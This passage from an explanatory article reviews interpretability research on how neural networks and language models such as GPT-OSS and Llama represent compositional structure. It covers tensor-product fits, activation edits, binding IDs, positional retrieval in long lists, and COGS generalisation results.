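For example, GPT-OSS reads −2 + 3 × −4, for which the answer is −14. The researchers take the model's own vectors, subtract the equation's term for 3 in its role, and add the term for 8 in the same role:

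edited vector = original vector − W(f₃⊗r) + W(f₈⊗r).

The vectors for the tokens after the 3 also contain some information about it, so they need the same edit with their own roles, in every layer. If the equation correctly describes how the model uses these terms, GPT-OSS should now answer −34, as if it had read −2 + 8 × −4. It gave the expected answer in 97.8 per cent of edits of this type. The edit contains no information about the new answer, so GPT-OSS must have calculated it from the changed number.

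Surgery can also move an element to a new role. After GPT-OSS reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting "polite" as an adjective on the object and adding it as an adjective on the subject should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. When the task was to change the tense, such edits worked 98.0 per cent of the time for adjectives, 95.8 per cent for relative clauses and 89.2 per cent for prepositional phrases. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

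Editing only the affected token's vector usually worked almost as well as editing more vectors when replacing an element, but much less well when moving one. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and spreads information about structure over several vectors.

These edits might change only a word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that move a word between the same two positions but different grammatical roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth, and from the subject's modifier to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move again takes it from fifth place to eighth, but from the object to the object's modifier. If only word order mattered,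 each edit should also work on the other sentence.

For sentences like these in the tense task, the matching edits always worked and the swapped edits never did. The difference was smaller for sentences with relative clauses. When the edit moved an adjective towards the start of such a sentence, the swapped edits still succeeded 39 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 98 and 100 per cent for the matching ones. GPT-OSS is sensitive to grammatical position in these tasks, but word order evidently affects the results too.

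These experiments show that the output depends on the parts the equation identifies. But a network with an arbitrary vector for every pairing of letter and position could pass the same test. If its state were the sum of separately learned vectors for "Q in first place", "M in second place" and "Z in third place", researchers could subtract the vector for "Z in third place" and add the one for "U in third place". The edit would work even if the vector for "U in third place" had nothing in common with the one for "U in first place".

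### Withholding pairs from the fit

To rule out arbitrary pair vectors, McCoy and colleagues fit the equation without certain pairings and then test it on inputs that contain them. In the letter experiments, the fitting data never have A in first place or C in third, although both letters appear elsewhere and other letters appear in those places. Multiplying the fitted vector for C by the fitted vector for third place should give the right result if the network combines letters and places in a regular way, but not if it has an arbitrary vector for "C in third place", which can't be worked out from the fitting data.

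An equation without regular binding could still get some lists right by elimination. If it was fitted without examples of A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, it can still place M, Q and W correctly in the list A M C D Q W. That leaves three letters for three places, so a random guess is right one time in 3! = 6. For n withheld letter-position pairs the baseline is 1/n!, which is 1 for a single pair, 0.5 for two, 0.17 for three and 0.04 for four. An input with a single withheld pair is therefore no test, and the useful evidence comes from inputs with several.

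McCoy and colleagues tested DISCOVER on two encoders they had built with known structure. One combined letter and position vectors as a tensor product representation (TPR), and the other assigned a random vector to each letter-position pair. They trained a decoder on each encoder to copy lists, and both systems were over 99 per cent accurate. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well when no pairs were withheld, so an ordinary DISCOVER score does not distinguish them. When pairs were withheld, it still fitted the TPR encoder but failed completely on the other.

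A poor score can come from a poor fit as well as from an irregular network. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the fitted equation can learn a separate code for every pair even when the network's code is regular. McCoy and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty that favours fewer dimensions. For one small transformer that interleaves letters from the two ends of a list, the penalty raised accuracy on two withheld pairs from 0.54 to 0.97.

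Most of the networks passed the test. When larger numbers of pairs were withheld, eleven of the twelve combinations of network type and letter task were well above the baseline on average, although results for some combinations varied considerably between training runs. GPT-OSS was well above the baseline on five of its six tasks.

The two exceptions were a standard transformer on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The transformer's result is puzzling because the same fitting method scored 1.0 on the separate withheld pairs that McCoy and colleagues used to choose the strength of the penalty. The weak result may depend on which letters and places they withheld. In arithmetic, the corresponding score for two withheld pairs was only 0.43 even with the best penalty, below the baseline of 0.5. The fit may have had too little data, since there are only ten digits and three were missing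 from each position. GPT-OSS may instead encode numbers less regularly than words. The data are consistent with both explanations. Arithmetic is also the task on which the equation reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy the most.

In all these experiments, McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the fitted equation, not from the network under study. For example, GPT-OSS was trained on a vast amount of text, in which common nouns surely occurred as both subjects and objects. The test therefore shows that these networks represent combinations from their training data in an orderly way. It does not cover combinations missing from that data, which SCAN's add-jump split does test.

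### What a successful fit leaves open

A successful fit does not identify the exact roles that a network uses. Roles that count from both ends can also fit a network that counts only from the left, because the fit can give "third of four" and "third of six" the same vector. McCoy and colleagues note that identifying the exact roles would require simplifying the equation until any further simplification reduced accuracy, which they did not do. A successful fit also does not show which role-filler pairs each layer encodes. The researchers assumed the same pairs in all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although some layers may encode only a subset.

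The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The letter networks were nearly perfect, and GPT-OSS did well on everything except syllogisms. A short conventional program could solve any of the six tasks without error. One would most expect to find orderly representations under these conditions, and the results don't show whether the same order is present when a model makes mistakes.

DISCOVER describes the vectors but not the computation that uses them. In the letter experiments, the original decoder turns the substitute vectors into a list, and in the GPT-OSS experiments, the model computes the answer with its own weights. McCoy and colleagues leave the question of how later parts of a network process the structure to future work. Vegner and colleagues warn that in a system with several modules, one unsystematic module before the output can hide systematic representations in earlier modules.

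DISCOVER would need different scoring to detect a network whose states are orderly but whose decoder has learned the wrong rule. In such a network, even a perfect equation for the states leads to wrong answers, which DISCOVER counts as failures. Researchers would have to check whether the substitute vectors reproduce the network's own answers, right or wrong, and fit the equation to states from combinations the network had never seen in training.

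## Networks that mark position in more than one way

In a three-letter list, the third letter from the left is also the last letter. A network trained only on such lists can mark that letter by counting from the left, from the right, or both, and give the same answers. Several role schemes may therefore fit its states equally well. The difference matters only for inputs such as five-letter lists, where the third letter is no longer the last. Small networks trained on lists show signs of more than one scheme, and so do large language models when they recall which item belongs to which name.

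### How the task shapes the scheme

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to copy lists of one to six digits. Bidirectional roles, which record each digit's position from both ends of the list, best fit the network that read and wrote from left to right. Given the equation's vectors with these roles, the network's decoder copied over 99 per cent of the lists correctly. Left-to-right roles, which the researchers had expected the network to use, fit fairly well, with 87 per cent copied correctly. With right-to-left roles, the decoder copied only 11 per cent.

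McCoy and colleagues call such roles mildly bidirectional. The network relies mostly on an item's position counted from the left, so treating "third of four" and "third of six" as the same role causes few errors. Some lists still come out wrong without the count from the right.

The balance between these ways of marking position changes with the task. McCoy and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three other tasks, including interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the two ends of the list (3 4 0 becomes 3 0 4). The table gives the percentage of lists that each decoder decoded correctly from the equation's vectors.

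| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbour-based | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reversing | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Interleaving | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sorting | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

All five schemes fit the sorting network about equally well. Sorting does not depend on the original order, so the network apparently discarded it, and any scheme can reproduce a code without order by giving all its roles the same vector. Bidirectional roles can similarly reproduce a count from the left alone, so their near-perfect scores are less informative than the gap between those scores and the one-directional ones. For reversing, the count from the right fits almost as well as bidirectional roles, so the network may well use only that count. For interleaving, neither count alone scores above 27 per cent, so the network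 evidently relies on information about both ends.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the comparison with letters in 2026, training ten copies of each of four types of network on each task. Bidirectional roles scored at least 97 per cent on average for every combination of network type and task. Left-to-right roles generally fitted the copying networks better than right-to-left roles did, while right-to-left roles generally fitted the reversing networks better. Most interleaving networks needed positions counted from both ends. There were exceptions, so the type of network also makes some difference.

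How a network marks position seems to depend more on its decoder than on its encoder. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues combined three kinds of encoder (left-to-right, two-directional and tree-shaped) with the same three kinds of decoder. Networks with a left-to-right decoder had mildly bidirectional roles whatever their encoder, and networks with a tree-shaped decoder had roles based on positions in a tree. None of the schemes fitted the networks with a two-directional decoder well. Training adjusts the encoder only through its effect on the decoder's output, so the encoder will tend to mark position in whatever way helps the decoder on the training lists, which need not help on other lists.

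Another way to compare schemes is to choose inputs for which they make different predictions. Take the equation

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know".

Both sides of the equation reduce to "now" in third place if a network counts from the left, but not if it counts from the right, because "see" is second to last in one phrase and last in the other. McCoy and colleagues tried many such equations on four sentence encoders published between 2013 and 2017. For three of the encoders, the equations that hold under bidirectional roles came closest to being true. The two sides still differed by about a quarter to nearly half of the average distance between vectors, so these encoders followed the scheme only loosely.

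### An illustration: the third letter or the last?

The following network is invented, but it shows how two harmless codes can come into conflict. Suppose each letter's role vector has two halves. One half marks the letter's place from the left and has length s, and the other marks its place from the right and has length 1. Different places have vectors with no overlap. The role of the letter in place i from the left and place j from the right is then

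r(i, j) = (s·uᵢ, vⱼ).

A decoder with a single reading vector learns to report the third letter, but all its training lists have three letters. It could succeed by using the left half of the role vector, the right half, or any mixture of the two. Gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the mixture r(3, 1)/(s² + 1), which returns the third letter at full strength in every three-letter list.

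For the five-letter list A B C D E, the same reading vector returns

s²/(s² + 1) · C + 1/(s² + 1) · E.

If the left half is twice as long as the right (s = 2), this is 0.8 C + 0.2 E, and the decoder outputs C. If it is half as long (s = 0.5), the weights swap and the decoder outputs E. If the halves are equally long, C and E tie. The output therefore depends on the relative strength of the two codes, which had no effect on any answer during training.

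Both C and E are consistent with the training examples, which never distinguished "third" from "last". Whether the network has made an error depends on which rule the tester intended. The state is not the source of any error, because it records both counts correctly for all five letters and would support either answer. Training on lists of different lengths would have required the decoder to use one count rather than the other.

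### Roles that nobody had thought of

Researchers who choose the role schemes can find only the ones they think of. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) avoided this limit by training a second network to assign a role to each word. They applied it to a recurrent network that had learned SCAN's commands from a random split and that translated 98.5 per cent of the test commands correctly.

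None of the six hand-made role schemes fitted this network well. With the best, which was based on neighbouring words, the decoder translated 44 per cent of the commands correctly, and with bidirectional roles it translated 11 per cent. With the learned roles it translated 94.8 per cent, or 92.4 per cent when every word had to take exactly one role from a fixed set.

The second network could use up to 50 roles but used only 16, which Soulos and colleagues then interpreted by hand. For "jump around left after walk thrice", the roles are these:

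| Word | jump | around | left | after | walk | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 11 | 36 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

Role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after", and role 30 (not in this example) occurs only with the word "and". The decoder could use these roles to determine whether there are two subcommands and which to carry out first. Role 8 marks the last word before "after", and role 46 marks the last word of the whole command. These positions are useful to mark because "twice" or "thrice", if present, always comes last in its subcommand.

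However, the same role can mean different things in different commands. In a command without "and" or "after", role 8 marks the word "opposite" if the command ends in "twice". In "jump left", role 46 marks the first word, "jump". A decoder would therefore have to identify the kind of command before it could interpret role 46.

Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that predict every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of commands. A separate rule for each word in each command would have required 151,688 rules, and they argue that the much smaller number helps explain why the network handles new commands from the random split. They also suggest that the scheme's complexity may explain why such networks fail on harder splits. This is a hypothesis, since they did not analyse a network trained on a harder split or compare this one with a network that had a simpler scheme.

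The 16 learned roles might also conceal a simpler scheme in the SCAN network, just as bidirectional roles can conceal a count from the left. The training of the second network favoured giving each word a single role and each role a single word, but did not favour simple schemes. One possible simpler scheme, which was not among the six, would count positions separately within each subcommand.

### Word order and grammar in one language model

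Language models also seem to mark position in more than one way. When McCoy and colleagues fitted equations to seven models' vectors for the full stop after a sentence, equations with roles based on word order fitted much better than those with roles based on grammar. Yet the researchers' edits in the tense task had shown that one of the seven, GPT-OSS, is also sensitive to grammatical position.

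The two results come from different vectors and different tests, so they do not conflict. The decoder that read the full stops had to reproduce the sentence word for word, which requires word order but no grammar, and it may have ignored grammatical information in the vectors. Together, the results suggest that a single model can carry both codes and that the task determines which one affects the output.

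### Tags that link a name to an item

A different kind of position matters when a text lists several pairs. It might place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models from the LLaMA and Pythia families do this with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. A model adds one tag to the vectors for "Alice" and "France" and another to the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand":

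Alice + a₁, France + b₁, Bob + a₂, Thailand + b₂.

Each tag consists of two vectors, one for the name (a) and one for the country (b). Plain addition is enough because every word has its own vector, so the tags never merge into a single sum.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 examples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30b then placed Alice in Thailand's capital and Bob in France's. Measured against the original text, its accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored the accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

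The tags are vectors that can be more or less similar to one another, not discrete labels. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags for two pairs in LLaMA-13b with others. The model answered accurately when the new tags were far apart, but when they were close together its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two countries. Similar tags thus cause the same difficulty as overlapping role vectors. However, Feng and Steinhardt placed the tags close together themselves, so the experiment does not show how often a model does so on its own.

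Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that this kind of tag has a simple geometry. They gave Llama 2 and other models lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as one that began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one box contained. In the middle layers, the vectors for the boxes line up along a direction that encodes their order in the list. Dai and colleagues call this code the ordering ID.

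They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step, Llama 2 answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". The third step should have produced the fourth item, "coat", but the answer was still "map", and the fourth step produced the fifth item, "string". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or skip the next.

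The code records which pair a box belongs to, not how many words precede it. When Dai and colleagues put filler words in front of the list, the boxes' values barely changed. Similarly, when Feng and Steinhardt altered the encoded word positions of names and countries, the model mostly still paired them correctly. The code is also almost as clear when the text mentions a box and an object one after the other without relating them, so it primarily records order, which a model can then use to find the matching item.

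### Three ways to find the same item

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether order alone explains how models find items. They distinguish three kinds of retrieval. Suppose a model is given the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves.

- Positional retrieval looks up the fourth pair.
- Lexical retrieval looks for the pair that contains "Tim".
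- Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

All three find "tea", so ordinary questions cannot tell them apart. To make them disagree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", which asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector for the last word of this prompt, from the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, into the model's run on the first text. The copied vector tells the model what to look up, but the three kinds of retrieval now give different results:

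| Retrieval | What the copied vector indicates | Answer from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

If the model still answers "tea", the copied vector had no effect.

Models need reflexive retrieval for some questions, although it looks redundant. These models process text from left to right, so the vector for "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" cannot contain anything about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot search for a name labelled "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" in the vector for "tea", retrieve that pointer when "tea" occurs in the question, and follow it to the name.

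Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied vector contains the answer itself or a pointer to it. They copied the vector from texts whose answer did not occur in the first text. If the vector already held the answer, the model should have produced the missing word, but it did not. It did produce the word when they copied from the next layer, after retrieval had begun.

### Position fades in the middle of a long list

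The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. Most tasks used groups of three items, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, with up to 20 groups in a text.

In texts with 20 groups, positional retrieval almost completely determined the answer when the copied vector indicated the first or last group. When the vector indicated a middle group, positional retrieval accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the remaining answers followed the lexical or reflexive signal. Others matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the indicated position, which suggests that the model represented that position only approximately.

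Earlier studies that used only two or three groups had found that position alone described models well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two models with 3 to 20 groups, and positional retrieval from the middle weakened as the number grew. Adding groups also lengthens the text, so they padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to the length of a 20-group text. The results were similar to those without padding, so the number of groups mattered more than the length. Linear probes of the models' states showed the same pattern. They could easily identify the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, especially in longer lists.

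This resembles the confusion that Feng and Steinhardt produced with neighbouring tags. Perhaps the tags for the middle of a long list lie so close together that a model cannot reliably tell them apart. The two findings come from different models, and no single experiment has connected them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the three signals in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

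Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest when p is near the middle. The positional signal therefore spreads over several neighbouring groups, while the other two each apply to only one. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on which group the signal indicates.

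They fitted the formula to the answers of the smallest Gemma model on the music task and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula averaged 0.95. Using position alone, which puts all the probability on group p, averaged 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Replacing the bell curve with an exact position lowered the full formula's score to 0.85.

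The relative importance of the other two signals depends on the answer's position in its group. If the answer comes first, leaving out the reflexive term lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.69, whereas leaving out the lexical term lowers it by only 0.01. If the answer comes last, the lexical term matters much more.

### Do conflicting signals cause mistakes?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' interventions show that the three signals can lead a model to three different answers, and that the positional signal alone often leads to the wrong group. When the copied vector indicated a name or item that did not occur in the text, the model could use only position, and its answers scattered around the group that position indicated. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with whichever of the other two was dominant, the model consistently chose the group that both signals indicated.

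Researchers can only infer whether such conflicts cause mistakes on unedited text. In these experiments, copying a vector from one text into another created the conflict. The names and items within each text were all different, so the signals agreed without intervention. In one set of experiments, Gemma answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly without intervention, so it appears that the lexical and reflexive signals usually make up for the vagueness of the positional one. A text about two people named Ann would be a more natural test, because the name would fit two groups.

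Very long texts may weaken this protection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 words and word fragments in total. As the filler increased, the lexical signal had less effect on Gemma's answers and the positional signal became vaguer. With the most filler, the positional signal was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents (the "lost in the middle" problem). This is plausible, but their evidence comes from how the model responded to copied vectors. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the items a model wrongly recalls from real documents tend to be neighbours of the right ones.

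## Structure that is imprecise or covers only familiar combinations

The vague signal for the middle of a long list is an example of imprecise structure. A word may contribute nearly, but not exactly, the same thing to every vector it is part of, and the small differences can be enough to make an answer wrong. Structure can also cover only familiar combinations. A network may combine words and positions very regularly in the pairings that occurred in training but have no sensible representation for a new pairing. Researchers have found signs of imprecision in large language models. Limited coverage is still mostly a hypothesis, although it would explain how a network can have orderly representations and still generalise badly.

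### Reading a sentence back from its full stop

The evidence on imprecision comes from McCoy and colleagues' experiments on full stops. The language models they studied process text from left to right, so the full stop is the first point at which a vector can contain information about the whole sentence. They collected full-stop vectors from five layers of each of seven models, including GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and the much older GPT-2, after three kinds of text:

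- lists of three to five nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness"
- simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet"
- complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer"

McCoy and colleagues trained separate transformers, or decoders, to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone, because language models don't normally do this. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoders reconstructed every simple sentence, and typically more than 85 per cent of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences.

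The researchers then fitted equations for tensor product representations (TPRs) to the full-stop vectors. They gave the decoders the vectors these equations produced in place of the originals, without retraining the decoders. For lists, equations with roles that count from both ends produced vectors that worked about as well as the language models' own. Roles based on the preceding word did much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 roles that count from both ends. For complex sentences, the decoders did better with the equations' vectors than with the originals, often by a wide margin. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent.

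The difference is small when measured per word. The example about the polite runner has 12 words. If errors fell on each word independently, a decoder that got 97.2 per cent of words right would reconstruct 71 per cent of such sentences, and one that got 99.7 per cent right would reconstruct 96 per cent. A slight imprecision can therefore cause errors in more than a quarter of the sentences.

The full-stop vectors probably encode mainly word order. Word order fitted them better than grammar did, and the word-for-word task does not seem to be the reason. When McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out each sentence's grammatical structure, word order still gave the best results.

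### Why the substitute worked better than the original

The improvement is surprising because the decoders had trained on the original vectors, and the equation was only an imitation of them. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that each original vector consists of a regular part and a deviation:

vector = W(Σ f⊗r) + b + deviation.

A decoder trained on many such vectors learns to rely on the regular part, because that part relates to the words in the same way every time. The deviation makes it decode some vectors incorrectly. The fitted equation reproduces only the regular part, so the decoder gets the pattern it relies on without the deviation. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model's vectors imperfectly realise an ideal structure. If that structure were absent, a decoder trained on those vectors could not have learned to use it.

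Other results support the claim that the structure exists. The researchers could replace single words by editing the full-stop vectors, and their equations extended to word-position pairs left out of the fit. Imprecision would also cause the most error where roles are similar, because exact unbinding amplifies noise when role vectors overlap.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the equation starts from the sentence itself. It supplies "magician" at full strength even if GPT-OSS's own vector barely encodes the word. The 96 per cent therefore shows how well the decoder can read a complete and regular code. It doesn't show that the original vector contained all of this information, obscured only by noise.

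The deviation may also be noise only for the decoder's task. GPT-OSS uses its vectors to predict what comes next, and any information they hold about the topic or the likely next sentence would be noise for a decoder that only has to repeat the last sentence.

Most importantly, the decoder was new. GPT-OSS never has to reconstruct a sentence from the vector for its full stop, because it can consult the vectors for the earlier words directly. So the experiment does not show that imprecision causes any of GPT-OSS's mistakes, and the experiments on six tasks suggest that it is not the main cause. Substituting more regular vectors did not make GPT-OSS noticeably more accurate, even on syllogisms, where it had plenty of room for improvement. If imprecision caused most of its errors on syllogisms, the substitutes should have removed many of them. Errors in the fitted equation may have cancelled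 out the gain, but it seems more likely that GPT-OSS goes wrong in what it does with the vectors.

### Limitivism

McCoy and colleagues see the imprecision as support for one position in an old debate about neural networks and symbols. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, and that symbolic descriptions are at best rough summaries of what a network does. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland defended this view in the 1980s. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it contains one.

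Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, lies between the two. It holds that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this limit is unlimited training, unlimited size or the absence of noise.

Their experiments count against eliminativism, since equations built from symbols and positions predict how the networks respond to edits. The evidence against implementationalism is weaker. McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits to GPT-OSS worked 90.3 per cent of the time, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. But an edit can also fail because their equation describes a role slightly inaccurately. The full-stop result is better evidence, because the equation did better than the original in that case.

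Limitivism is also rather easy to confirm, since almost any result between failure and perfection fits it. An implementationalist could reply that the voltages in an ordinary computer also vary slightly, and nobody concludes that the computer is only approximately symbolic. The deviations matter only if they affect what the system does.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that deviations from exact compositional structure help neural networks process language, because they might let a network combine rules with statistical knowledge. Neural networks handle ordinary text better than any known symbolic program, and much of language follows rules only loosely. For example, "red" refers to different colours in "red hair" and "red wine", and a representation to which "red" always contributes the same thing would not capture the difference.

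This is plausible, but their experiments could not have detected it. A short program could solve all six GPT-OSS tasks, so even useful deviations would not have improved performance on them. A better test would replace the model's vectors with the equation's while the model works on ordinary text. If the deviations are just noise, the replacement should not hurt performance.

### Orderly vectors in a lookup table

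McCoy and colleagues also suggest that networks with compositional representations may generalise poorly because they develop this structure only for combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Its best-known result is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers questioned how well this holds, but McCoy and colleagues assume it for the sake of argument.

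Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Let "man" be (1, 0), "woman" (1, 1), "king" (3, 0) and "queen" (3, 1). Then

king − man + woman = (3, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1) = queen.

Word2vec is only a lookup table, although its vectors look as if it had built "queen" from a royal part and a female part. Each word has its own entry, which starts with random numbers and which training adjusts separately. "Queen" ends up in the right place because of the contexts in which it occurs. If it never occurred in the training text, its entry would keep its random starting values, say (−0.4, 0.2). The sum would still come to (3, 1), but the table would have no entry there. The other entries would be as orderly as before, so a researcher who examined only those would find nothing wrong.

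The memoriser in Evans's toy language, which Russin and colleagues discuss, has a similar gap. The word2vec case is easier to misjudge because its entries are also arranged systematically, so even inspecting the internal states could mislead.

The same could happen with pairs of letters and positions. McCoy and colleagues used an encoder that gave each pair a random vector, and they left it untrained because training might have pushed the vectors into a regular arrangement. If they had trained it, it could have passed the test on every pair in the training data and still had only a random vector for any pair missing from that data.

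### From lookup tables to larger networks

McCoy and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis for the networks they studied, because those networks are not lookup tables. A transformer starts from the same vector for "hedgehog" whether the word is a subject or an object, and processes both with the same weights, so some regularity should carry over to new pairings. However, later layers mix the word with its context, and training has adjusted that mixing only for the pairings in the training data. The architecture alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger, and the withheld-pair test doesn't show this either, because the researchers withheld pairs from the equation but not from the network.

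To test the hypothesis, researchers could train a network on lists that never have C in third place and fit an equation to its states for those lists. They could then give the network new lists with C in third place and compare its states with the equation's predictions. For the lists that it gets wrong, they could also feed the predicted vector to its decoder. The four possible outcomes point to different faults:

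| Network's own state | Decoder's answer from the predicted vector | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the prediction | Right | Imprecise structure |
| Close to the prediction | Wrong | The decoder |
| Far from the prediction | Right | Structure that does not cover the new pairing |
| Far from the prediction | Wrong | Both encoder and decoder, or a poor equation |

The equation itself may be poor, so the researchers would also need to leave out some familiar pairs when fitting it and check that it predicts those pairs correctly.

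### One sentence about a hedgehog

To illustrate poor generalisation, McCoy and colleagues cite *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a benchmark in which a network has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula represents a hedgehog, a cake and an act of eating, and marks the hedgehog as the eater. "Hedgehog" occurs in just one of the 24,155 training examples, as a subject. The test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The benchmark has 21 cases of this general kind, with 1,000 test sentences each.

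Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) from scratch. All three translated 96 to 99 per cent of ordinary test sentences into the correct formula, but averaged 16 to 35 per cent across the 21 cases. They also tried 100 training examples for each critical word instead of one. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas in three of the cases.

| Case | Examples of the critical word | Transformer | LSTM, both directions | LSTM, left to right |
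|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject becomes object ("hedgehog") | 1 | 31 | 5 | 18 |
| Subject becomes object ("hedgehog") | 100 | 86 | 93 | 91 |
| Object becomes subject ("cockroach") | 1 | 87 | 28 | 51 |
| Object becomes subject ("cockroach") | 100 | 86 | 98 | 97 |
| Phrase such as "on the table" moves from object to subject | no critical word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transformer's accuracy on "hedgehog" as an object rose from 31 to 86 per cent when the number of training sentences containing the word rose from one to 100, even though the word was never an object in any of them. This doesn't fit the simplest form of the coverage hypothesis. If a network had structure only for pairings it had met, the extra sentences should have made no difference. The main problem was apparently that one sentence is too little to learn a good vector for the word, so the vector had hardly moved from its starting values.

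The decoder also had little training on the word, because only one training formula contained the symbol "hedgehog". For "Emma appreciated the hedgehog", a transformer output the asterisk that stands for "the" and stopped. Kim and Linzen measured only outputs, so their results can't show how much of the failure came from the encoder and how much from the decoder.

Cases with a familiar word in a familiar kind of sentence test lexical generalisation. The last row of the table tests structural generalisation, in which the sentence pattern itself is new. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but in the test they modified subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). Regular binding is not enough here, because no word in training had the role of a noun inside a phrase that modifies the subject. An equation fitted to the training sentences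 would therefore have no vector for that role, and the network would have to build it out of familiar ones. The network also nearly always failed on sentences with deeper nesting than any in training, and in about 90 per cent of those errors it ended its formula too early.

### Later scores on COGS

Later results have largely superseded the scores from 2020. *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) reports 87.4 per cent for a modified transformer that predicts a graph instead of a written formula. It also cites 81 per cent for a standard transformer with carefully chosen starting weights, so much of the original failure came from the training set-up. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that training on other text first also helped significantly, even when that text was code or contained no English.

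Recent language models score in the same range. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct formulas, the models scored 81.1 and 82.1 per cent respectively. Further training that rewarded only completely correct formulas raised the scores to 83.9 and 83.2 per cent. Both models are small and old by present standards.

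An overall score in the eighties is weak evidence of structural generalisation, because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical. A network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 85.7 per cent. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites models that come close to this, with accuracies near 90 per cent on the lexical cases and near zero on the structural ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains the difference by noting that the lexical cases only require a network to fill fixed templates with different words.

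Structural failure can be partial, however. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system that gets all 18 lexical cases right and also handles deeper nesting, but scores zero when a phrase moves from the object to the subject. The paper attributes this to the training data, which never required the system to attach such a phrase on the subject side of the verb. If so, the training data lacked a grammatical operation rather than a word.

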